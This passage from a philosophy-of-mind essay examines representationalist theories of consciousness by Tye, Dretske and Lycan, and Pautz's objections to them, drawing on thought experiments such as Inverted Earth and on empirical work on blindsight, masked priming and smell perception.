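
Its content is nonconceptual because Ruth can see the tomato's colour without having a matching concept. People can see millions of colours but have far fewer colour concepts, and Ruth may be able to think of this one only as a slightly orange red. Bourget and Mendelovici say that Tye never defined this condition precisely, though some of his remarks in 2000 suggest that it concerns whether we can pick out the same property on another occasion. Ruth might be unable to tell tomorrow whether another tomato was exactly the same shade. The condition rules out thoughts and standing beliefs about red, which represent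 it using concepts.

Finally, the content is poised because the state can directly affect the systems that form beliefs and desires. Ruth may be daydreaming and form no belief about the tomato, but her visual state could still give her one. Tye needs this condition to rule out early visual processing, which could represent red nonconceptually without being conscious.

The conditions give sensible results for simple systems. The sorting machine has no beliefs for its voltage to be poised to affect, so Tye can deny that the machine is conscious. The same goes for a single-celled organism with states that indicate light and dark. Pautz notes that Tye thinks consciousness arose only when creatures became capable of thought and reason. Pautz adds that this makes the theory circular unless we can explain thought without mentioning experience. We can't do that if the phenomenal intentionality theorists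 are right that thoughts get their content from experience.

### Dretske and Lycan

On Dretske's theory, Ruth's state represents red if it has the function of indicating red. For experience, evolution supplies this function. Dretske calls such innate representations systemic and counts their content as nonconceptual. Suppose Ruth learns to tell two varieties of tomato apart and so acquires a state that indicates one of them. That state is not systemic, so what it indicates does not contribute to the phenomenal character of her experience.

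Early visual processing is presumably also innate, so being systemic can't be enough. Dretske is less explicit than Tye about unconscious representation, but he sometimes adds that an experience has the function of supplying information to the systems that form beliefs. This differs slightly from Tye's condition. Suppose an injury cuts the connection between Ruth's visual system and the rest of her mind. Her visual state would still have the function of informing her beliefs, but it would no longer be ready to affect them. Dretske's condition would seem to allow that she still has the experience, while Tye's would not.

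Lycan explains more of an experience's character by its manner of representation than Tye does. He holds that each sense has its own manner, which is a matter of functional role, although he doesn't say exactly which role. If Ruth sees that a tomato is round and also feels that it is round, the two experiences can differ in character even if they represent the same shape, because one state plays a visual role and the other a tactile one. Tye would look for a difference in content, and he could point out that only the visual experience represents the tomato's colour.

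Lycan also separates sensory quality from what it is like to experience it, which Tye and Dretske treat as one thing. A daydreaming driver stops at a red light without being aware of the light or of braking. Lycan says that the driver saw the redness, so a sensory quality was present, but that there need not have been anything it was like for him to see it. On this view, explaining experience in Nagel's sense requires an account of awareness as well as of sensory quality, and for Lycan awareness involves the mind representing its own states.

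### Where the gap reappears

Suppose Tye's conditions pick out exactly the conscious states. We can then put his theory into the argument from representation by letting Rf be the truth that Ruth's visual state meets all four. Mary could work out Rf in her room by tracing the signals from Ruth's eyes to the systems that form Ruth's beliefs. But could she infer from Rf that Ruth has an experience?

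An unconscious state could have abstract, nonconceptual content about red, so the poised condition must be what distinguishes conscious states from unconscious ones. A state is poised when it is ready to affect beliefs and desires. Joseph Levine's question about functional roles applies here too. Why should a state's playing this role mean that there is something it is like to be in it? Ruth's zombie twin has a visual state that is just as ready to affect what the twin believes and does.

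As Chalmers argues, adding evolutionary history or relations to the environment leaves the same question open. Lycan's theory has the same difficulty in its account of awareness. If awareness is the mind's representation of its own states, the twin also represents its own states, at least functionally.

Chalmers had already made a version of this criticism in 1996, and he credits other versions to Warfield (1999), Vinueza (2000) and Kriegel (2002). They all make the point that an argument for representationalism is not yet an argument for a reductive account of what makes a representation conscious. Kriegel also appealed to unconscious representation, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies, this refutes only the view that any representation is enough for consciousness, which practically nobody holds. Scott Sturgeon seems to go further, objecting that whatever special kind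 of representation the theorist chooses could occur unconsciously. The encyclopedia answers that this objection either confuses different senses of "conscious" or simply denies the theory.

That is a reasonable answer if Sturgeon is trying to refute Tye, because Tye thinks a poised representation of the right kind just is an experience. But the other critics need only ask for a reason to believe that being poised is enough for experience, which doesn't beg the question.

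Seager and Bourget doubt that Tye's conditions pick out the right states. Vision has many stages, and several of them affect what we experience. Later stages represent more abstract features, such as what kind of object is in view, and it would be inefficient for the brain to pass on all the earlier information along with these features. So some of the states that contribute to experience probably occur well before the boundary of the belief-forming systems, and Tye can't require every conscious state to be at that boundary. If he requires only that a conscious state be apt to affect those systems, the requirement is too weak, because stimuli that people don't consciously see can also affect what they think.

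Tye might reply that the boundary is not a place in the brain, and that an early state is poised if it has its own route to belief. The argument also depends on a guess about how economical the brain is. But Seager and Bourget think even a condition that fitted all the data would do nothing to solve the hard problem, because we would still have to explain why states that meet it are experiences.

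### Moving the burden to content

Chalmers cites Stoljar for a related criticism about what experiences represent. As we saw, he thinks that representing a physical colour doesn't fix the character of an experience, and that if we choose a property that does fix it, Mary couldn't work out that Ruth's experience represents that property.

A similar choice arises for pain. Suppose Ruth stubs her toe. On a view Tye defended in 2008, her pain represents that her toe is damaged and that the damage is bad. Bourget and Mendelovici think it plausible that a state could track damage, but doubt that representing damage captures how the pain feels. Badness seems to capture part of the feeling, but it is unclear how a state of Ruth's nervous system could track badness.

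Lycan avoids this problem by treating the awfulness of pain as functional. He says that morphine leaves the throbbing of a headache but takes away the urge to make it stop, which suggests that these are separate parts of the pain. On his view, the throbbing represents a disorder, and the awfulness consists in effects such as distraction and the desire for it to end. This is a plausible account of what morphine does, but it goes back to explaining the awfulness by functional role rather than by content.

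Moods are harder to account for, because a mood like sudden elation doesn't seem to be about anything in particular. In 1995, Tye suggested that moods represent departures from a normal balance in the body. By 2008, he thought that at least some of them represent the world in general as having certain emotional qualities. The later view better fits how elation feels, but makes it harder to explain how a physical state could track an emotional quality of the whole world.

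Bourget and Mendelovici have each tried to do without manners of representation. On their view, conscious and unconscious states differ only in what they represent. Early visual processing might represent something less determinate than the exact shade that Ruth sees. There would then be no phenomenal manner to replace. But content alone would have to account for the difference between conscious and unconscious states, and people can seemingly represent the same things without the experience. Someone who has been blind from birth can presumably have beliefs about red. One could reply that only an experience can represent red in the special way that matters, but a reductive theorist would still have to say what is special about that way without mentioning experience.

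Berger keeps the functional approach but rejects tracking. He builds on David Rosenthal's work, which starts with the colour differences a creature can detect. From these we can draw a map on which red is closer to orange than to green. To explain why Ruth can tell the colours apart, we posit a matching set of states in her visual system. On Berger's view, a state represents red because its place among these states corresponds to red's place on the map. The method requires the map to be asymmetrical, so that no two colours occupy equivalent places. It also implies that nothing could see only one colour, whereas tracking theories allow this.

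Berger leaves it to others to say why a state is conscious. Rosenthal answers that a state is conscious when we have a suitable thought about it, and this answer would need its own bridge premise.

### What would justify the identity

Tye can say that we should accept the identity because it explains so much, just as people accept that water is H2O. He doesn't claim that Mary could infer Ruth's experience from the fact that Ruth's state is poised. Pautz also defends representationalism as the best explanation of what we know about experience.

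The view that having an experience is representing certain properties would explain more than hallucinations and after-images. If we change the colour that an experience represents, we also change what the experience is like, and Jackson has pointed out that changing what it is like also seems to change what it represents. Even someone whose experiences were all hallucinations could learn from them that a circle is more like an oval than a square. All of this would make sense on this view, because we can represent a property that nothing around us has.

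But none of these facts is evidence for the reduction, because we could explain them just as easily if Ruth represented the tomato in a way that we could not describe without mentioning experience. Pautz accepts this explanatory argument and rejects the reductive theories of Tye and Dretske.

According to Bourget and Mendelovici, one point in favour of the reductive theories is that they offer a method for predicting which experiences go with which physical states. We would like to make such predictions so that we could tell whether a comatose patient is in pain or whether there is anything it is like to be an ant. On Tye's theory, what a physical state tracks determines what the experience is like, and whether the state is poised determines whether it is conscious at all. Bourget and Mendelovici think it is hard even to imagine a different general method, and they say that every existing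 theory that comes close to making such predictions, including those of Baars and Francis Crick, works in this way. They nevertheless doubt that the method gives the right results.

Even if it did, we couldn't conclude that the experience is the physical state, because Chalmers could use the same method and say that it relies on a law of nature connecting poised states with experiences. Tye's view is simpler because it needs no such law.

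Simplicity can be a good reason to believe in an identity. If a village receives anonymous letters that stop whenever the night watchman is ill, the simplest explanation is that he writes them. But if a neighbour says she saw someone posting a letter while the watchman was asleep in his chair, we have to explain what she saw, and can't just reply that one man is simpler than two. People who find zombies conceivable, or who think that Mary learns a new fact, believe they have similar evidence against Tye. Some materialists explain such evidence by saying that we have special concepts for our own experiences. Tye once defended an account of these concepts, but by 2009 he had become a critic of the approach.

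### Inverted Earth and Swampman

Tye, Dretske and Lycan think that what Ruth's states represent depends partly on her surroundings or her history, and that the character of her experience depends on what those states represent. They therefore reject most people's assumption that what it is like to be Ruth at a given moment depends only on what is going on inside her. Tye says that neuroscientists who look for phenomenal character in the brain are looking in the wrong place, because it "is in the world".

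Ned Block's story of Inverted Earth is a problem for this view. Inverted Earth is like our planet except that everything has the opposite colour, so ripe tomatoes are green and grass is red. The people there use colour words the other way round, and call their green tomatoes "red". One night somebody takes Ruth there in her sleep and fits a device to her optic nerves that reverses the colours she sees. When she wakes up, everything looks normal to her. At first, her visual state when she looks at a ripe tomato still represents red, so she is wrong about the tomato's colour. But if what a state represents depends on what it currently tracks, then after enough years the same state will represent green. Yet it seems ripe tomatoes would still look the same to her.

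If Block is right, this case is a counterexample to the bridge premise without involving zombies. Ruth's state comes to represent green and remains poised, abstract and nonconceptual, but she doesn't have the kind of experience people on Earth have when they look at grass.

Dretske can give the answer we considered for Fred. Ruth's visual state evolved to indicate red, so its content never changes, and the tomatoes keep looking red to her although they are green.

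Lycan instead accepts that the content would change, and says that what it is like for Ruth would change with it. She wouldn't notice, because her memories would change too. When she thought the tomatoes looked the same as they had thirty years earlier, she would be misremembering how they used to look. Tye later developed this reply about memory in more detail.

Seager and Bourget object that, if the tomatoes came to look green to Ruth, we could make the change obvious by removing the device and sending her straight back to Earth. Our red tomatoes would put her in the state that had come to represent green, so they should look green to her, and she should be astonished. But surely everything would look normal to her. Lycan can reply that Ruth's words would have changed their meaning too. She would say of a tomato, "That looks red", but by "red" she would mean green, as people on Inverted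 Earth do. So he needn't predict astonishment, but he must say that her experience is completely different from the one she had the day before she left, even though she is in the same internal state and uses the same words.

Chalmers asks what Ruth would experience while her state changed from representing red to representing green. There would presumably be a period when it didn't definitely represent either, and it is hard to imagine an experience that is indeterminate between the two. Lycan replies that perceptual content may be less indeterminate than the content of thought, but even a brief period of indeterminacy would raise the question.

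Dretske's reliance on evolution also causes trouble with the duplicate of Ruth that forms in a swamp by chance, a version of Donald Davidson's Swampman. On Dretske's theory, as on Millikan's, the duplicate represents nothing, and Dretske accepted that there is therefore nothing it is like to be it. Tye revised his theory of representation in 2000 so that such a creature would be conscious. Bourget and Mendelovici think the revised theory escapes both Inverted Earth and Swampman only by being implausibly ad hoc. Lycan favours a broadly evolutionary account of content without settling on a particular one, and any such account will have difficulty with the duplicate.

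Dretske's answer doesn't commit him to zombies of the kind Chalmers describes. The duplicate's body is exactly like Ruth's, but the physical history of the world is different, so Dretske can still hold that the complete physical truth necessitates every truth about experience. The duplicate isn't a counterexample to the bridge premise either. If it is conscious, it has phenomenal representation without functional representation, but the bridge premise requires only that the right functional representation be sufficient for phenomenal representation. Dretske, however, claims that the two are identical, so he can't allow either to occur without the other.

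Locating part of the experience in the past or in the surroundings also makes it hard to see how experiences cause behaviour. When Ruth sees a tomato and reaches for it, what goes on inside her body at the time should be enough to explain her arm's movement. Dretske agrees that the character of her experience is not an immediate cause of the movement, but he thinks it has a different explanatory role. For instance, her state's function of indicating red may explain why she tends to be in that state when something red is there. Bourget and Mendelovici reply that this doesn't restore the seemingly obvious claim that the way the tomato looks to Ruth makes her reach for it.

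### Representationalism without reduction

Many of these difficulties disappear if, like Chalmers, we keep the claim that phenomenal character is a kind of representation but stop trying to describe that kind in functional terms. We can still explain hallucinations and after-images as inaccurate representations. We can also study the structure of an experience by asking what it represents, which Bourget and Mendelovici think might help us see how experience relates to the brain.

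Some philosophers say that a conscious state represents something because of its phenomenal character. A review of the collection *Phenomenal Intentionality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticises Kriegel for talking this way, since if one property explains another, they seem to be two different properties. Nonreductive representationalists avoid this problem by saying that there is only one property, and that we can't fully describe it without mentioning experience.

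Kriegel, in *Reductive Representationalism and Emotional Phenomenology*, argues against reductive theories on the ground that what a conscious state is like depends partly on how it represents, not only on what it represents. For example, Ruth might think about the end of the season with dread, and a colleague might think about it with eager anticipation. This is a good objection to the view that content alone distinguishes conscious states. It is less of a problem for Lycan, who can say that dread and eager anticipation have different functional roles.

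Pautz has a more ambitious argument, which starts from findings about smell, pain and colour. He thinks they show that the character of an experience depends on what happens in the brain, not on what the brain's states track. He then considers a brain that has always been alone in empty space, but whose activity happens to match that of Ruth's brain as she looks at a tomato. If Pautz is right, this brain has her experience, so it phenomenally represents roundness. But it has never interacted with anything round, and none of its states has the function of indicating roundness. He concludes that phenomenal representation can't be indication or any other physical relation.

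Tye and Dretske would deny that the brain has any experiences, because it has never been connected to the world in the right way. The argument is therefore only as strong as the evidence that experience depends on the brain alone.

Pautz's conclusion is compatible with materialism. He suggests that being in a certain brain state might fully ground phenomenally representing a certain property, even if we can't define phenomenal representation in physical terms. Special laws would connect brain states with the properties they enable us to represent. Dualists also need laws connecting brain states with experiences, but on the materialist version of Pautz's view, the same physical facts could not have existed without the same experiences.

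## Evidence from unconscious perception and from smell

Experiments bear on part of the dispute between Tye and his critics. If people respond to things they do not experience, functional representation can occur without phenomenal representation. If a person's experience can change while her brain continues to track the same thing, tracking does not determine what her experience is like.

### Responding without seeing

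In the early 1970s, surgeons removed a tangle of abnormal blood vessels from the visual cortex of a man known as D.B. The operation left him blind in most of the left half of his visual field. Weiskrantz, Warrington and colleagues flashed spots of light in the blind region and asked him to reach for them (*Visual Capacity in the Hemianopic Field Following a Restricted Occipital Ablation*, 1974). They also asked him to guess whether a line there was vertical or horizontal, and whether a figure was an X or an O. Random guesses would have been right half the time, but he was nearly always right if the figures were large enough. He said he saw nothing and was only guessing, and his results surprised him. Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight.

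Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007), in *Post-Decision Wagering Objectively Measures Awareness*, used bets to test another patient, G.Y., who had been blind on his right side since a childhood accident. On each of 200 trials, he said whether a faint pattern had appeared on that side, then bet a small or a large sum on his answer. He was right about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If he had known when he was right, he would have bet the large sum on those trials, but he did so on only about half of them.

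Healthy people can show something similar in what psychologists call masked priming. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (1998), in *Imaging Unconscious Semantic Priming*, flashed a number for 43 milliseconds, with a string of random letters before and after it, and then showed a second number clearly. Participants pressed a key to say whether the second number was larger or smaller than 5. They were about 24 milliseconds faster when both numbers were on the same side of 5. But when asked whether a first number had appeared, they did not do reliably better than chance.

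The participants seem to have compared the first number with 5 without seeing it. But the same few numbers served as both first and second numbers, so participants might have learned to connect each number's shape with a key. Naccache and Dehaene later found the effect with first numbers that participants had never judged, which makes this explanation less likely.

### Unseen, or barely seen?

These results are evidence of unconscious perception only if people who say they saw nothing had no experience of the stimulus. In a hearing test, someone who presses the button only when she is certain won't press it for some faint beeps that she heard. D.B. may likewise have had a very faint experience and declined to call it seeing.

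Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human Observers Have Optimal Introspective Access to Perceptual Processes Even for Visually Masked Stimuli*, designed an experiment that avoids this problem. Each trial had two brief displays, one with a masked striped pattern and one with only the mask. Participants had to say which way the stripes tilted in each display, including the one without stripes, and then choose which answer to bet on. Even a cautious participant had to choose, so the experiment could detect awareness she might otherwise have been reluctant to report. If people could perceive the tilt without awareness, their answers about the real pattern would be better than chance while their bets were not. Peters and Lau found no sign of this, because once people could judge the tilt, they could also tell which answer was worth betting on.

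Peters and Lau tested healthy people with one kind of pattern, so their result doesn't show that unconscious perception never happens. But Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, raised the same suspicion about patients. He argued that they have some conscious vision in the blind region but are reluctant to report it because it is unlike ordinary sight. Some of the patients' remarks support him. G.Y., for example, sometimes compared a fast-moving stimulus on his blind side to a dark shadow.

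Michel and Lau (2021), in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, replied that Phillips can explain some of the studies individually but has difficulty explaining several of the main findings together. They agreed that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli. In other cases, a patient's awareness is clearly worse than one would expect from how well he discriminates stimuli, and Michel and Lau think this relative difference is what makes blindsight important. They also denied that a reluctance to say "I saw it" is always just a way of answering questions. The brain might set a high threshold for treating a signal as something seen, in which case the reluctance would be evidence about the patient's perception.

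The same disagreement has since extended to people with undamaged brains who miss something because they are attending to something else. In *Sensitivity to Visual Features in Inattentional Blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) tested about 25,000 people, most of them just once. An unexpected shape crossed the screen while they were busy with another task. Those who said they had noticed nothing still did better than chance when guessing where it had been or what colour it was. The researchers, who include Phillips, concluded that many of them had been dimly aware of it. Someone who believes in unconscious perception could describe the same guesses as blindsight in healthy people, so the result mainly shows that people's denial of having noticed something is weak evidence that they weren't aware of it.

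Michel and Lau's relative difference seems to me the most secure finding here. It suggests that how well someone responds to a thing and how vividly she experiences it can vary separately, though it doesn't give us a clear case of functional representation with no phenomenal representation.

### What blindsight lacks

If Phillips is wrong and D.B. had no experience at all of the X, then a state can carry information about an X, and guide correct answers about it, without being an experience. But most people already accept this, since the tomato-sorting machine responds to red tomatoes and hardly anyone thinks it experiences them.

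Blindsight would count against Tye's theory only if D.B.'s visual state met all of its conditions for experience, and the state doesn't seem to have been poised to affect his beliefs. D.B. formed no belief that there was an X in front of him, and thought he was guessing. If he had been thirsty and there had been a glass of water in his blind region, he would not have reached for it until somebody asked him to guess where it was. On Tye's theory, then, he should have had no experience of the X, which is what he reported.

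Masked priming is a slightly bigger problem for Tye, because it supports Seager and Bourget's point that unseen stimuli can affect what people think. Tye can reply that a poised state must supply the content of a belief, whereas the unseen number only made one response a little easier than another. That distinction is reasonable, but anyone who holds a theory of this kind then has to specify exactly which effects count.

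Ned Block imagined a more difficult case in *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness* (1995). Suppose a blindsight patient learns to prompt himself to guess, without an experimenter. After enough practice, he no longer has to guess and just finds himself knowing that there is an X on his left, the way the answer to a problem can pop into one's head. He can mention the X, reason about it and walk around it, but he says that this is nothing like seeing an X on his right, where his vision is normal. Block called this superblindsight, and did not claim that anyone has it. The information about the X would be fully available for reasoning and report (Block's "access consciousness"), yet the patient would have no visual experience of it.

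Tye can accept that superblindsight seems possible, because the patient's thought that there is an X uses the concept of an X, and Tye requires nonconceptual content for experience, of the kind that lets Ruth see a shade of red she has no word for. Dennett made the related point that the superblindsighter knows very little compared with someone who sees. He knows that there is an X, but presumably not its exact colour, its thickness, or how far its left arm is from the edge of the card. If he had all those details at once, and could scan and describe them as fast as Ruth can, it would be much harder to believe that he had no visual experience.

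To refute Tye, we would need someone whose visual state was as detailed as ordinary sight and supplied his beliefs directly and without prompting, but was not an experience. The superblindsighter tells us that his state is not an experience, but his telling us is itself a difference in function, because his state on the left leads him to say "I don't see it" and his state on the right leads him to say "I do". If we removed that difference as well, he would say that he saw the X, and experimenters would record him as seeing it. An experiment that relies on reports can therefore separate experience from some functions, but never from all of them. A type-A materialist will say that this is because there is nothing left to separate, and Chalmers will say that it is a limit on what experimenters can observe, but the results would be the same on either view.

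### Smells and molecules

The second kind of evidence concerns people who are certainly conscious, and bears on what makes their experience the way it is. On a theory like Tye's, a smell is a type of molecule in the air, and Ruth smells it by being in a poised state that tracks that type.

Suppose Ruth sniffs three bottles, containing citral, a form of limonene and a form of carvone. The first two have slightly different citrus smells, and the third smells of mint. Yet limonene is chemically much more like carvone than like citral, since limonene and carvone both contain a ring of carbon atoms and citral is a chain. If the smells are the molecules, we might expect the second smell to resemble the third. Pautz uses these chemicals to argue that what we smell depends on the brain and not on the molecules.

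The mismatch is common. Dikeçligil and Gottfried (2023), in *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do*, mention that molecules from five different structural classes all smell of musk, while the mirror images of those molecules do not. Pautz's stronger claim, that no measure of molecular similarity predicts similarity of smell, now looks too strong. In a 2017 competition that Dikeçligil and Gottfried describe, 22 teams trained computer models to predict smells from chemical features. The models predicted intensity and pleasantness well. For 19 more specific descriptions, the correlation between prediction and rating was only 0.21 for individual people and 0.41 for the group average, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would be useless. Later models have done considerably better. So molecular structure predicts smell to some extent, but one could not tell which molecules smell alike just from which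 ones a chemist would call alike.

For the claim about the brain, Pautz relies on an experiment that Howard and colleagues published in 2009. They used functional MRI to scan the brains of people sniffing four easily distinguished substances. According to slides by the MacMillan Group (2019), a chemistry laboratory at Princeton, these smelled of mint, rose, banana and lemon, and a second set had three minty, three woody and three citrus substances. The experimenters compared patterns of activity across many small volumes of tissue, not just a region's average activity. In the posterior piriform cortex, which receives signals from the nose by way of the olfactory bulb, substances with similar patterns were also the ones that people rated as smelling alike. Two minty substances, for example, produced more similar patterns than a minty one and a woody one.

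Gottfried, Winston and Dolan (2006), in *Dissociable Codes of Odor Quality and Odorant Structure in Human Piriform Cortex*, had earlier tried to separate the smell from the molecule more directly. People took two sniffs in a row of substances that smelled of either lemon or vegetables and were either alcohols or aldehydes. A brain region usually responds less to the second of two stimuli if it represents them as the same. The posterior piriform cortex responded less when the smell was repeated, whether or not the chemical type was, while the anterior part responded less when the chemical type was repeated, regardless of smell.

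Pautz describes the match between smells and brain patterns in the 2009 experiment as "a perfect agreement", which is much stronger than the evidence. The experimenters found a match in one region but not in three others they checked, including the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. Sagar, Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *High-precision mapping reveals the structure of odor coding in the human brain*, then scanned three people for 18 hours each while they smelled 160 substances, and found the best match in the orbitofrontal cortex. Even there, the correlations between how alike two smells seemed and how alike the brain patterns were were only 0.06, 0.07 and 0.12 for the three people. They are small partly because brain scans are noisy, and with 12,720 pairs of smells they are very unlikely to be due to chance. But in the team's further check against statistical bias,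 the orbitofrontal cortex was the only area where perceived similarity predicted the brain patterns better than molecular similarity did. This check doesn't support the claim, in a summary by the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA's *Hot Off the Press*, 2023), that most olfactory areas represent how a substance smells rather than its structure.

Recordings from single cells complicate the picture further. Kehl, Mackay and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, recorded from neurons in awake people who were rating and naming smells. According to the summary of their results in *Single‐Neuron Responses to Odor‐Related Words in the Human Amygdala*, neurons in the piriform cortex mainly encode which chemical is present, while those in the amygdala and hippocampus reflect how it smells to the person. In mice, Pashkovski, Iurilli and colleagues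 found that activity in the piriform cortex reflects chemical relationships between substances, but groups related ones together more strongly than activity in the olfactory bulb does. Dikeçligil and Gottfried say it is still "largely open to debate" how far the human piriform cortex reflects the smell and how far it reflects the molecule. Gottfried took part in the 2006, 2009 and 2023 experiments.

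Pautz doesn't need the match to be in any particular region. But it is unsurprising that some part of the brain matches people's ratings, because something in the brain produces them, and Tye would expect this too. Pautz agrees that we can't refute Tye just by finding that a difference in the brain accompanies every difference in experience. His argument requires the brain patterns to match the experiences in cases where the things tracked do not, so it depends mostly on the mismatch between the experiences and the molecules.

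### Colour and pain

There are similar mismatches in other senses. Blue looks more like purple than like green. But Pautz, in *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, says that the way blue things reflect light is, if anything, more like the way green things reflect it. Brain scans by Brouwer and Heeger showed that similar colours produce similar patterns of activity in a visual region called V4, and that if we arrange these patterns by similarity they form a circle, like the colour wheel. In the case of pain, Pautz says that researchers generally think its intensity depends on how fast certain neurons fire. The size of the bodily damage, which Tye's theory would pick out as what the pain tracks, predicts the intensity very badly. (Anyone who has had a paper cut will find this easy to believe.)

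A tracking theorist can look for a better external property. Alex Byrne and David Hilbert suggested that we see surfaces as having different proportions of a few basic hues. Purple is then partly bluish and partly reddish, so it has something in common with blue that green lacks. For smell, the property might be biological rather than chemical. Dikeçligil and Gottfried suggest that the olfactory system may group smells by what their sources mean to an animal, such as flowers being things to approach. If smelling citral and smelling limonene both represent something like the presence of citrus fruit, the difference between the molecules no longer matters.

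This is the best reply available to a tracking theorist, because molecules are not the only candidates for what a smell represents. But it faces two problems. First, Ruth can tell citral from limonene, so neither smell can represent only "citrus fruit". Second, the more we choose the external property to fit how things smell or look to us, the more our own nervous system seems to determine which external similarities count. Byrne and Hilbert's proportions, for instance, depend on how human eyes compare different kinds of light. Surfaces do have those properties, but we would have no reason to pick them out if our eyes worked differently.

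### Two people and one molecule

Pautz describes an imaginary case meant to show that no choice of this kind will save the theory. In our version, a woman called Vera belongs to a population that evolved differently from Ruth's. When Ruth smells limonene, her brain pattern is close to the one she has for citral, so she groups limonene with the citrus smells. When Vera smells limonene, her brain pattern is close to the one she has for carvone, so she groups it with the mints. But natural selection gave both patterns the same function of indicating limonene.

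On Tye's and Dretske's theories, limonene should smell exactly the same to both women, because their states track the same molecule. Pautz thinks it would smell of citrus to Ruth and of mint to Vera. He points to evidence that in real people similar brain patterns go with similar smells, and says we should expect the same of Vera. He says his case therefore doesn't rest only on our being able to conceive of it, as the inverted spectrum and zombie arguments do.

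Real people do differ somewhat like this. In the study by Sagar and colleagues, one person's judgements of which smells were alike correlated only weakly with another's, at about 0.17. Some of this variation comes from the nose. People with certain variants of one receptor gene are less sensitive to androstenone, a musky substance, and find it less unpleasant. A tracking theorist can say that these people's states track androstenone less well. It is harder to say this about an effect of expectation that Dikeçligil and Gottfried describe, because the molecules and the receptors stay the same. People agree that the contents of a paper bag smell of fine cheese when the bag is labelled "parmigiano reggiano", but find the same substance unbearable when it is labelled "vomit".

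However, the label may change only how people feel about the smell and what they take it to be, which Lycan could attribute to functional role. In another experiment, the smell itself clearly changed, but so did the tracking. People could not at first tell two mirror-image molecules apart. After the experimenters paired one of them with a mild electric shock, people could tell them apart, and their brain patterns for the two were more distinct. Before the shocks, a single state tracked both molecules, and afterwards a separate state tracked each. Tye can therefore explain the new difference in smell just as well as Pautz can. To decide between them, we need a case where the smell changes while the tracking stays the same, and Pautz has to stipulate that this happens in Vera's case.

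A defender of tracking could object to the stipulation. If Vera's ancestors evolved to group limonene with mint, treating the two alike presumably had some advantage, perhaps because limonene came from plants that were useful in the same way as mint. On a theory like Millikan's, Vera's state would then represent something different from Ruth's, and a difference in their experiences would be unsurprising. But Pautz could change the story so that the grouping is an accidental by-product of how her population's brains developed and gave no advantage, since nothing we know about evolution rules that out.

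Tye could instead insist that limonene smells the same to both women, although one says it smells like lemon and the other says mint. Vera would then be wrong about which of her own experiences resemble each other, and so would everyone she knew. This is possible, but it makes people much worse judges of their experiences than we normally suppose, and Tye relied on such judgements when he argued from transparency. I think Pautz has the stronger argument. The two women track the same thing and their states are equally poised, so if limonene smells different to them, tracking and poise are not enough to determine what an experience is like.

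### A brain in the void

If the brain determines what Ruth smells, perhaps it could do so without the outside world. One example would be Pautz's lone brain in empty space, whose activity happens to match that of Ruth's brain as she looks at a tomato. Pautz leaves out the eyes, because a surgeon can produce visual experiences by stimulating the cortex, and the systems that control movement, because someone who is completely paralysed can still see a tomato. He includes whatever else in the brain the experience requires.

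His conclusion that phenomenal representation isn't tracking depends on three premises:

1. Experience depends only on what is going on in the brain.
2. Nobody could have Ruth's experience without its being an experience as of something round.
3. The lone brain does not track roundness, and no other suitable physical or functional relation connects it with roundness.

Pautz supports the second premise by contrasting the experience with a sentence. The words "a round thing is present" could have meant that a triangular thing was present, but an experience exactly like Ruth's could not have been an experience as of a triangle moving to the right. The lone brain also seems to be under an illusion, which requires that things seem to it to be a certain way.

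Dretske and Tye reject the first premise, and so deny that the lone brain has any experience. Pautz thinks the best argument for their view is about shape. If we consider only a pattern of firing neurons, it seems arbitrary that it should give someone an experience as of something round rather than something square. But if round things normally cause the pattern, its connection with roundness explains why the experience is as of something round.

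The evidence about smell and colour doesn't answer this argument, because our experience of shape normally matches what the brain tracks. If one line looks twice as long as another, the length that the brain tracks is normally about twice as great too. Pautz acknowledges this, but extends his conclusion from colour to shape because a single account of all experience would be simpler and because we never see a colour without seeing it spread over some area. But a tracking theorist can use the same reasoning to go from shape to colour. Also, two features that always occur together can have different explanations. Every coin has a weight and a value, but its weight depends on the metal and its value on the law. So someone could accept everything Pautz says about smell and still think that we see shapes only because we live among things that have them.

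Pautz reports another answer, which he doesn't fully endorse, based on Chalmers's suspicion that, given modern physics, nothing in the world has the simple roundness that seems to be in front of Ruth. A tomato has only some complicated physical property that we call its shape. If so, her brain can't have come to represent roundness by tracking it. This would defeat the tracking theorist's explanation, but most philosophers are more confident that tomatoes are round than of any theory on which they aren't.

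The third premise is also open to question. The lone brain's states might be related to one another in the same way that shapes are. For example, its state for a circle might be more like its state for an oval than like its state for a square. That would connect the brain to roundness even if it had never encountered anything round. But many other things could be related in the same way, just as we could swap the red and green tomatoes in Ruth's thoughts without affecting her inferences. Similarity of structure may narrow down what the lone brain represents, but it doesn't seem to single out roundness.

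### Functions inside the head

Even if Pautz is right about both cases, he has refuted only theories that explain the character of an experience by what it tracks. Ruth and Vera track the same molecule, but they are not functionally alike. They sort smells differently, and different states play the citrus and mint roles in their brains. On Berger's theory, a state gets its quality from its place on a map of what the creature can discriminate. Limonene is next to citral on Ruth's map and next to carvone on Vera's, so it should smell of citrus to Ruth and of mint to Vera, which is the answer Pautz wants. The experiments on smell, if anything, support Berger's theory, since they compare how a person ranks smells by similarity with how her brain states are arranged, as his theory does.

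The lone brain doesn't refute such theories either. Pautz stipulates that it contains whatever the experience requires. If Ruth's experience requires her visual state to be available to systems for memory and reasoning, then the lone brain must include those systems, and its internal functioning will be like Ruth's. Functionalists would face a stronger objection if a few ounces of visual cortex were enough for the experience, but nobody has shown that.

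So a materialist could give up tracking, appeal only to functions inside the head, and accept all the data. The bridge premise would then have to be that the right internal organisation is enough for phenomenal representation. The experiments on smell don't support that premise over its denial. They compare brain scans with people's ratings of which substances smell alike, and Ruth's zombie twin, if such a thing is possible, would give the same ratings and have the same scans.

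## Materialist replies: one property under two concepts, or no phenomenal representation

A materialist can agree with Chalmers that "represents" has two meanings. A type-B materialist, who accepts the epistemic gap but thinks consciousness is physical, can say that both meanings pick out the same property. An illusionist says that nobody phenomenally represents anything, and that we only have to explain why people are so sure they do.

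### Two descriptions of one thing

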